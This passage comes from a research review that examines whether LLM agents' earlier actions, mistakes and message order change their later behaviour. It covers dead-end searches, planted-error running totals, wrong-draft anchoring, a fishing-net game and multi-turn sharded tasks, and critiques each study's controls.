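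The safest conclusion is that a record of work on one route can keep some agents on that route. There is no evidence that the agent's responsibility for the work matters, which would be needed to call this escalation of commitment in Staw's sense. A broader sunk-cost effect remains possible, because ten searches made by another assistant are also past spending that nobody can recover. To test for it, an evaluator could keep the ten dead-end searches identical and vary only their stated price, for example one dollar each in one copy of the test and a hundred in the other. If the agent stayed on the route more often after the expensive searches, even though future searches cost the same in both copies, the spending itself would be having an effect.

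### Dead ends the agents entered themselves

A model might never make ten searches along a useless chain on its own, so Xiao and Yu also ran a version without an invented history. They rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. The agent again had 12 calls in total.

Most agents that reached a normal search recovered by switching. Nine of the ten models switched in at least 77% of these runs, and Haiku 4.5 switched in 49%. Qwen3-Next, which had got badly stuck on the invented history, switched in 24 of 25.

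But those 25 runs were all that remained of 200, because in the rest the agent stopped before its sixth search. The share of runs that reached a normal search ranged from 12.5% for Qwen3-Next to 99.5% for Opus 5. The agent may well have continued in runs where it already had low confidence in its route, and an agent that stopped early may have accepted the dead end as the answer. The experiment also had no comparison group whose first five searches led somewhere neutral. It shows that agents can leave a dead end their own searches led to, but it doesn't estimate how much the earlier work held them back.

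### Filling fishing nets

Some tasks give an agent a reason to stay because leaving destroys useful progress. A test on such a task has to measure whether the agent stays longer than that progress justifies. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a fishing game from research on people.

The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. In each round, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and the player takes one of the three offers. A net holds 33 units of a single animal, so switching to another animal empties it. The offers drift from round to round and sometimes jump.

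Suppose a net contains 20 units of crab, and the game offers 2 units of crab or 6 of fish per round. If the offers stay the same, finishing the crab takes 7 more rounds, while starting again with fish takes 6, so the player should switch. With 28 units in the net, finishing takes only 3 rounds, so the player should stay. The contents of the net matter only because they reduce the remaining work, as with a half-finished program.

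Molinaro and colleagues used a planning model to calculate the value of abandoning the current net relative to continuing at each point. They then estimated the indifference point, the relative value at which a player is equally likely to stay or leave. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative one means leaving too early. Each model played 40 games.

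| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled | Chose the best alternative after leaving a poor option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to estimate | not reported | not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B overstayed about as much as people did, and GPT-5 stayed longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever left, giving up its first choice of animal in only 10 of the 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, left too early and filled about half as many nets as people. It also often gave invalid answers, so its low score may reflect erratic play more than a reaction to past effort.

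A model can have an indifference point similar to people's and still play differently. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people did, partly because it was worse at choosing what to switch to. Gemini 2.5 Pro might resemble people because the human data was public and could have been in its training set, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge.

Unlike the dead-end experiment, the game measures persistence against an ideal. But the game doesn't vary the past while holding the present fixed, so it can't show path dependence as defined here. A model may keep filling its net because it plans badly, or because the prompt lists the net's contents just before the new offers. To separate these causes from an effect of history, an evaluator could give two copies of the model the same net, the same offers and the same number of rounds left. One copy's record would show it filling the net over ten rounds,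 and the other's would start with the net already that full. A later section uses bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between uncertain options, to study whether identical starts lead to different end states.

### Why scenarios and actions disagree

A written scenario includes a direct question about whether to continue, but an agent in the middle of a task usually has to consider this without being asked. It can also detect that its approach is failing and still do nothing about it.

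Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured this gap. Their agents answered questions with a search tool that in some runs returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, then discarded that copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions.

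Continuing was often a poor decision. When forced to answer after five useless results, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, because it could often work out the answer from memory. When free to continue, it answered only one of the 284. This may be partly because the basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Stating both made the smaller open models answer, but mostly on the last action allowed, so they were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence.

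When given a working backup search, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. An obvious alternative is therefore enough to stop some models from persisting, which suggests that they had continued more because they lacked another option than because they were committed to the original tool.

None of this shows that past effort causes the persistence. A sunk-cost effect should make agents less willing to stop as failed searches accumulate. In a statistical analysis of the three smallest open models, each additional useless result lowered the probability of stopping by only 0.01 to 0.02. A sunk-cost effect would lower that probability, but these agents stopped so rarely that there was little room for a larger drop. They seem to have searched by default from the beginning.

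Scenarios also typically describe past work in a sentence or two, whereas Xiao and Yu's agents read ten complete searches, each an example of how to continue. If persistence comes mainly from continuing a pattern, ten examples should have more influence than a sentence about money. Scenarios may also lead a model to apply the common textbook advice to ignore sunk costs. Bose's invented projects gave the same null result as the textbook version, so the result doesn't depend on recognising a particular story, but a model could still apply the general advice whenever a prompt mentions money already spent, a cue that a list of failed searches lacks.

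Differences between models are another possible explanation. The scenario results come mainly from o4-mini, gpt-oss-120B and Jev, none of which appears in the dead-end, fishing or failing-search experiments. A direct comparison would use the same model and the same record. After the ten dead-end searches, an evaluator could ask one copy whether to stay on that route or try another, and let a second copy continue without being asked. If the first copy chose to switch and the second stayed, the difference would come from how the test presents the decision.

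## Testing whether an agent repeats its own mistakes

If reading its own earlier mistakes makes an agent more likely to make another (self-conditioning), its error rate will rise during a run. But errors can also accumulate because the record of the run gets longer, or because a hard task causes errors both early and late.

### A running total with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which mistakes can't come from poor planning or missing knowledge. They give the model a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 60 and "brain" is −45, the model should report 15. The model only has to carry out the user's instructions using the numbers in the dictionary.

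The score for a turn depends on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Scoring against the true total would make a single mistake look like a new one on every later turn.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

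To test for self-conditioning, the researchers planted errors in a chosen share of the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. As with the dead-end searches, the total drop in accuracy has two parts. The effect of length is the drop from the first turn when the history contains no errors. Self-conditioning is the further drop when an equally long history contains errors. Both drops appeared in the ordinary Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and accuracy at turn 100 kept falling as the share of planted errors rose.

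Three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the prompt contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct results rather than likely text, or because the program deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they start each calculation afresh. They didn't refer back to the earlier answers in their reasoning, which fits the second explanation. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps still got worse after a history with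 errors, so writing out steps was not enough by itself.

### How a rising error rate changes a run

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. At *p* = 0.99, that probability falls to one half after about 69 steps.

Now suppose the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 10% at every step after it. Self-conditioning would appear in the results as this increase.

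| Over 100 steps | Independent errors | Rate rises after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without any error | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Average number of errors per run | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Average error rate at step 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The first row is the same in both columns because a model has no mistakes of its own to read until it makes one. An evaluator who counts only flawless runs therefore can't detect self-conditioning, however strong it is. For the same reason, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so soon. An ordinary error rate of about 4.5% per turn would lead to a mistake in half of its runs within 15 turns.

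The difference matters most in work that can tolerate one mistake but not several. The second column implies that runs with at least one error have six or seven on average. A person can easily fix one wrong entry in a spreadsheet, but may miss some if there are six or seven.

### Wrong drafts that a model has already rejected

Reasoning protected models on the running total, but it doesn't on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems, presenting each problem either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions. The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step, state whether it was correct and then write a correct solution. Strong open models could solve these problems only some of the time, and each tested model tried every problem 16 times.

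The next table gives the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. In the third column, the prompt included repeated warnings that the draft was wrong. The last column includes only attempts in which the model correctly rejected the draft without any such warning.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labelled as wrong | Model rejected the draft itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
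| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% |

A wrong draft lowered accuracy for all six models, and labelling it as wrong did not fully restore any model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. The strongest commercial models were less affected. On the same problems, one wrong draft left Gemini 3 Pro at 99.4% and reduced GPT-5 from 91.1% to 84.8%.

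The last column is harder to interpret because it covers only attempts where the model rejected the draft, and a model that can find the error in a draft is more likely to be able to solve the problem. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly on these attempts, but the other five models did about as well as they had without a draft, or better. The column is good evidence that recognising an error doesn't always remove its influence, but only weak evidence that it usually does, because the selection favours success.

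One test of how a wrong draft affects later answers uses the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 4, 7 and 8, one solution is (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). Each expression can be drawn as a tree, and the distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. The wrong expression (8 + 4) × (7 − 1) is one change away from the solution. Models wrote expressions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had seen no draft. This was generally still true when they had correctly rejected the draft, and when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse its sound ideas.

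Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models on the running total but not here, probably because they never looked back at their earlier totals, whereas this prompt made them study the draft. Unlike a bare total, a draft also contains a line of argument to follow.

This isn't evidence of self-anchoring, since the prompt named no author and many of the drafts came from other models. The experiment also lacked a control with neutral text of the same length, but length is unlikely to be the main cause because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. In the test closest to an agent's situation, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while majority voting among independent attempts improved it.

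Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error in a draft. On problems from another competition, the training raised its accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. Before the training, its accuracy without a draft was 51.9%. But the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

Mistakes can also persist within a single stretch of reasoning, before any of it is deleted. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a "prefix dominance trap", in which a reasoning model struggles to recover from a short but poor opening. Experiments on this effect make a model continue from such an opening as if it had written it, which lowered one model's success by 19.88 percentage points. Deleting reasoning between turns may therefore protect a model from its earlier turns, but not from a bad start to the current one.

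### Copying the same wrong answer

A model that gets worse after reading a mistake might make a new mistake or repeat the old one. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, distinguished these possibilities using multiple-choice science questions. They wrote conversations in which the user asks the same question two, five or ten times and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time. The user then asks once more. They picked the wrong answer at random, so it was often one the model would rarely have chosen.

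If a model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would match the planted answer. The share was higher in all seven small open models, at 45–87% after two planted mistakes, 65–94% after five and 75–99% after ten.

The models' answers also became more uniform. Nam and colleagues measured this by the entropy of 50 answers to the same question:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

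Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that chose option *i*. Entropy is 2 when the answers are spread evenly over four options and 0 when they are all the same. The models' average entropy ranged from 0.58 to 1.30 without planted answers and from 0.02 to 0.68 after five. Nam and colleagues describe this drop as growing confidence, though entropy measures how consistently a model answers, not how sure it says it is.

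Entropy also fell when the planted answers were correct, so the effect isn't specific to mistakes. Responses to open-ended questions from real users also became less varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49.4 different responses in 50 attempts, but only 7.9 after a record that showed it giving one of those responses five times.

An agent's record seldom contains five identical exchanges, and when it does, adding a sixth is a natural way to continue the text. The closest equivalent in practice is an agent that keeps retrying a failed command. The results also don't show that models favour mistakes because the mistakes are their own. On spatial reasoning problems, accuracy in three commercial models fell by an average of 37% after mistakes presented as their own and 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user.

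Training on examples with planted errors made models much better at ignoring such errors. After three planted mistakes, Gemma 2 2B got 88.3% of the questions in a science test right, compared with 70.9% after the same training without the errors. However, the training didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several real attempts. A model's real mistakes tend to occur on questions it can't answer, and ignoring an earlier mistake doesn't make it able to answer them. An evaluator who plants random errors can therefore overestimate how well a remedy will work on real ones.

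### Failed actions in a simulated household

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household tasks, such as finding a bowl and putting it on a desk, and receives feedback on its actions. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions and 6.7% of runs in which failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record.

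That 33-point gap mixes the effect of reading about failures with the effect of having a hard task. To isolate the first effect, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway and continued copies from the same state of the world, with the same number of actions left. They inserted either one to three failed actions and their error messages, or the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The failed actions had changed nothing in the world. The table shows by how many percentage points each insertion changed the success rate when made a quarter of the way through the run.

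| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

Halfway through the run, the difference was between 2.0 and 3.0 points. The content of the failures therefore did some harm, even though knowing that an action isn't available should help an agent or at worst have no effect. But this harm was far smaller than the gap between natural runs, and three neutral turns caused about two thirds as much loss as three failed ones. The difference also didn't grow steadily with the number of failures, as it would have under simple self-conditioning.

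Three repeats of the test gave almost the same results. But all three used the same tasks, so their narrow intervals don't show how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also deleted agents' real failures from the record. Removing the latest failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Deletion also shortens the record, which may itself affect success. The second figure comes only from runs with at least two failures, and some of those agents may have been stuck repeating an invalid action. Deleting the repetitions could have broken the loop.

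### Earlier responses as examples to imitate

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for such loops. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism weights each earlier token by how much it contributes to the new one. Wan and colleagues found that a model gives unusually high weight to tokens near the same position in its earlier responses. For example, when it writes the tenth word of a response, it gives high weight to words around the tenth in previous responses. These high weights form a diagonal line on a grid that plots new tokens against old ones.

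They call the resulting tendency conversational inertia and explain it as in-context learning from the model's own earlier turns. As the conversation grew, attention to the model's earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to user-side text, which includes feedback from the environment, stayed about the same.

This would explain why agents copy both correct answers and mistakes so readily. But agents usually write every response in the same format, such as a thought followed by an action, so the model could attend to matching positions only to get the format right. The study also didn't interfere with this attention. A stronger test would block attention to the matching positions, leave the rest of the record visible, and check whether the agent still repeats itself.

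The proposed training remedy relies on the observation that inertia is weaker when the record is short. It has three steps:

1. At each point in a task, the model chooses one action after reading the full record and another after reading only the recent part.
2. The program discards cases where the two actions are the same.
3. Training makes the action from the short record more probable and the action from the full record less probable.

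The method needs no human examples and no information about which action was better. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced attention to matching positions by about 11%. It also raised the average score over eight environments from 54.4 to 59.0 when the model was given the full record. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

The method assumes that the action from the short record is usually better, which is wrong when the agent still needs something from older turns. In ALFWorld, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full record and 52.5 with only the last six turns. Training lowered Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld score with the full record from 61.0 to 59.5.

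The History Echoes framework describes persistence in two other ways. The first is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the simplest version, each turn either contains an error or doesn't. Let *a* be the probability of an error after an error, and *b* the probability of an error after a correct turn. The error rate in a long conversation is then:

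*b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

If *b* is 5% and *a* is 50%, the long-run rate is about 9%, and errors come in streaks of two on average. The second description is geometric and measures how close the model's internal states stay from one turn to the next. History Echoes finds that the two measures are strongly correlated, so the internal state tends to move little in conversations where a behaviour persists.

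Conversational inertia is a more specific claim, because it identifies the part of the old text that the model copies from. The geometric account allows a behaviour to persist when the wording changes, which fits the Game of 24 results better, since models there wrote new expressions that resembled the draft. It is less clear that close states cause anything, because similar responses would produce similar states anyway. A chain that depends only on the previous turn also does not capture Nam and colleagues' finding that five mistakes have a larger effect than one.

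### Mistakes that agents correct

In most of these experiments, the model gets no sign from its environment that it has made a mistake. In practice, agents often find out, for instance when a page fails to load or text appears in the wrong field. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens then. They collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them.

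The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help. They corrected 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks. Corrections typically took two or three steps, though one took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%.

Duan and colleagues then looked at cases where an agent corrected one error and later made another. Agents corrected the later error 76.0% of the time when it was the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time when it was a different type. Agents also tended to correct a repeated type of error at least as quickly as they had the first time. Duan and colleagues conclude that the first correction helps with the second.

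Agents may learn from their corrections, but the same pattern would appear if they learned nothing. Suppose an agent always corrects 90% of errors of some types and 20% of errors of others, and the two groups are equally common. An error it has just corrected probably belongs to the 90% group. The chance that it will correct another error of the same type is therefore (0.9² + 0.2²) / (0.9 + 0.2), or 77%, compared with 55% for a type picked at random. These figures are close to the study's, although no correction in the example influences a later one.

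An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by pausing an agent just after its second error and making two copies. One copy would keep the record of the first error and its correction, and the other would have neutral steps of the same length instead. If the first copy recovered more often, the earlier correction would be helping.

Even a clear benefit of this kind would be compatible with self-conditioning, because correcting errors and avoiding them are different abilities. In 200 of the 613 pairs of errors that Duan and colleagues examined, the agent corrected an error and later made another of the same type. The study doesn't report how often agents avoided a type of error after correcting it, so it can't show whether correcting an error makes another of the same type less likely.

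## Testing whether the order of information changes the final result

A user can give an agent the same facts in one message or over an afternoon. The shop in the earlier examples might explain at the start that it needs monthly reports by customer and supplier, or it might mention them only at step thirty. If the agent ends up with a different design in the two cases, even though switching would take little work, then the order of information has changed the result. To test this, researchers hold the facts fixed and vary when the model receives them. But the model replies between messages, so changing the order also changes what it has written by the end.

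### One task, whole or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits test questions into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, then the target, and finally the melting. Before the last message, the obvious answer is three hours. With melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

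Another language model plays the user. It chooses which shard to reveal next, rewords it to fit the conversation, and reveals at most one per turn. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the shards run out, and its score is that of its best attempt. This scoring gives an advantage to the split version, because a model that receives the whole task at once has only one attempt.

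The main comparison has three versions of each task:

- **Full:** the original question in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** the shards over several turns, with the model replying in between.

The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) covers 15 models and six kinds of task, with ten runs of each task. Sharded scores were on average 39% lower than full scores, while concatenated scores were only about 5% lower, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time from the full question, 86.5% from the concatenated shards and 46.0% from the sharded conversation.

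Spreading the input over several turns isn't enough to cause the loss either. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far, neither model did worse than when it got the whole document at once. A new sentence seldom makes the translation of an earlier one wrong, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. The loss may therefore depend on having to revise earlier answers, though one task and two models are weak evidence.

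Most problems remained solvable in the sharded version. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the wider gap means that models now succeeded in some runs and failed in others on problems they had previously solved almost every time.

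### What the drop leaves open

Laban and colleagues suggest that models guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. The drop in score doesn't establish this self-anchoring, because the sharded and concatenated versions differ in more than the model's earlier answers. In the sharded version, the requirements are scattered over several messages, and the latest contains only one of them. A model might respond to that message instead of the whole task, and score badly without relying on its earlier answers.

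A fourth version comes closer to a test. After a sharded conversation, the user says the earlier solutions were wrong and repeats every shard in a single list. This last message contains everything in the concatenated prompt, but scores were still lower than with that prompt. Something earlier in the conversation must have lowered them, but it could be the user's scattered messages, the model's replies, or both.

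By contrast, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer split tasks as they would answer the whole task, and the models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. This supports the view that the models already had the ability, but it doesn't show what had kept them from using it.

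*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that when a system searches for documents before answering, splitting the question can change its wording and lead the search tool to different documents. A difference between two runs that read different documents isn't path dependence. The study found that performance also dropped without any search, on questions that require combining several facts.

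### Replaying the conversation without the model's answers

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the model's replies separately from the rest of the conversation. They first ran the full and sharded versions with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores dropped by an average of about .186 from full to sharded, ranging from .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to .224 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced every model reply except the last in the finished sharded conversations with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write a new final answer.

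Over 2,973 conversations, the neutral replies raised the average score by only .027 (interval .013 to .041), about a seventh of the drop. The length-matched replies described earlier showed that length explains little of this.

The average change is small because large gains and losses mostly offset each other. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 when its earlier replies were replaced with "Acknowledged", so the other four models gained about .07 on average. Tasks that required calls to outside software gained .223, while programming tasks lost .133. Programming tasks probably did worse because an early draft of a program contains useful work as well as wrong guesses, and a model that can't see the draft has to write everything again from scattered requirements. The study didn't test this explanation.

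The same pattern appears in individual results. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would have happened on any rerun.

The replays also reuse the original user messages, which the simulated user chose and worded in response to the model's replies. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" might well have written something else, so the .027 excludes any effect the model's replies had by changing what the user wrote.

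### Editing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time, letting the model regenerate everything after it. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement raised the score. This percentage does not establish how often a single bad reply derails a conversation.

The 237 conversations are not a representative sample. The researchers considered only cases where the model had done well on the full task and clearly worse on the sharded one, which was true of 977 of the 2,989 cases with both scores. They then took up to eight from each combination of model and task, so a combination where such failures are rare counts as much as one where they are common. Some of the low sharded scores were due to bad luck, so rerunning the selected conversations tends to produce higher scores even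 if nothing else changes.

Each conversation also had about six chances to improve, since the study produced 1,440 usable replays. If the replacements had no effect but each new run independently had a 15% chance of a higher score, 62% of the conversations (1 − 0.85⁶) would still show at least one improvement. The result is less striking when counted by replacement. With each conversation given equal weight, 31.5% of replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm.

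Luck isn't the whole explanation, because replacing one reply helped more than leaving it in place, as in the unedited replays described earlier. On the same 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by .358 more than regenerating the final answer from the unchanged record. Qwen3-14B's own replies therefore did considerable harm in these conversations. The researchers had picked these conversations for their poor results, so the harm in an ordinary conversation is likely to be much smaller.

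No simple rule identified the influential replies. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it. The amount of attention Qwen3-14B gave to a reply also did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing. This is a reason to be cautious about the attention patterns behind conversational inertia, because a model can attend to a passage without that passage changing the outcome.

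### A request clarified too late

Sharding mixes many kinds of missing information. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, focuses on requests with more than one plausible meaning. In its opening example, a user asks for help polishing a memo for tomorrow's review. The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still plays down the failure.

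For an ideal reader, the order of the two messages would make no difference. Let *z* be what the user wants, *u* the ambiguous request and *c* the clarification. By Bayes' rule:

*p*(*z* | *u*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*z*) × *p*(*u*, *c* | *z*)

The right side is the same whichever message arrives first, as long as each message means the same thing in both positions. If the clarification rules out a board meeting, the final probability of that reading should be zero.

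Lin and colleagues tested two Gemini models on writing, planning and coding tasks, most of them from a set of 290 generated for the study. The table shows how often the final answer met the clarified request.

| Model | Full request | Clarification first | Ambiguity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Putting the ambiguity first lowered success by 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 points for Flash, compared with putting the clarification first. Both differences are larger than the drops from splitting up the request (4.2 and 6.9 points). But the percentages have no confidence intervals, and the repeated benchmark runs described earlier showed that identical runs can differ by several points.

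Lin and colleagues acknowledge that recency might explain part of the difference. A simple preference for recent text should work against their result, because the clarification comes last when the ambiguity comes first. But recency could still matter if the other version ends with the request, because the model then writes its answer right after reading what it has to produce. When the clarification comes last, the model may treat it as a small correction to work already done.

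The comparison also can't separate the effect of the order of the user's messages from the effect of the draft the model wrote between them. Researchers could test this by keeping the ambiguous message first and replacing the model's draft with a neutral reply, "Acknowledged". If success rose to the level of the clarification-first version, the draft would be responsible. If it stayed low, the order of the messages would be enough to cause the loss.

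### Traces of the abandoned reading

Lin and colleagues also looked for contamination, their term for words, content or structure from the abandoned reading that appear in the final answer. When the ambiguity came first, the average contamination score was 0.256 for coding, 0.141 for planning and 0.125 for writing. An early assumption about a program's inputs can shape all the code that follows, whereas a writer can change a memo's tone sentence by sentence. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction.

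Success was also lowest in coding, at 24.4% compared with 69.3% in writing. The coding tasks may have been harder in any order, so this gap doesn't show that order does more harm in coding. The evidence for greater harm is the contamination score, and that evidence would be stronger if the study compared both orders within each type of task.

These traces also seem too rare to explain most of the failures. In a related test with the ordinary conversation record, the models succeeded 43.2% of the time and had an average contamination score of 0.177. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, at most 18% of the answers contained any trace of the old reading. Since 57% failed, at least 39% of all answers would then have failed for some other reason.

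The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the two models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers, since Flash scored higher in all three versions. But a judge looking for traces of an old reading could find them in wording that suits both readings. Human judges who don't know which order produced each answer would be a useful check.

Shortening the record didn't remove the traces. When the model worked from a summary of the conversation, success rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but contamination also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of the summaries they analysed presented an open question as settled, and compacting an agent's record could have the same effect.

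### Telling the model to start over

If models patch an old answer when they should rebuild it, instructing them to rebuild it should help. Lin and colleagues told the model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero.

This fits their explanation, but the test was small. The intervention experiments used 200 runs in total. Even if all 200 had gone into this comparison, a difference of 10 points would not have been statistically significant in a simple test that ignores any pairing of tasks. The instruction may also have helped just by making the model more careful. Giving the same instruction to a model that had received the clarification first would show how much it helps when there is nothing to discard.

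Another experiment varied what the model did before it received the clarification:

| Policy | Committed to the wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Resolve the ambiguity, then write from the clarified request | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Asking first prevented the model from committing to the wrong reading in every run, but some contamination remained. Since there was no wrong commitment to cause it, the ambiguous wording of the request may be enough to produce some of it. If so, part of what looks like the effect of an early answer comes from the user's first message.

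### Reversing two phases of a business

Order can also matter when the facts themselves change, for example when an agent manages a profitable product and then an unprofitable one. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested this with a standard problem from operations research. A seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want, and leftover stock is worthless. The best order *q*\* satisfies:

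*P*(demand ≤ *q*\*) = (price − cost) / price

In the main version, the price is 12 and every demand from 1 to 300 is equally likely. With a cost of 3, the seller should order enough to cover demand 75% of the time, which is 225 units. With a cost of 9, the best order is 75. The model plays 15 rounds, with some runs starting at the lower cost and others at the higher one. The prompt includes the possible demand and the current cost, so the model doesn't need any information from the earlier phase in the later one.

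The paper reports that GPT-4 moved its order towards the previous round's demand 77.5% of the time early in the high-margin phase, and 80.0% early in the low-margin phase that followed. Liu and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of path dependence. But a model that always moved its order towards the latest demand, with no memory of anything else, would behave the same way in both phases.

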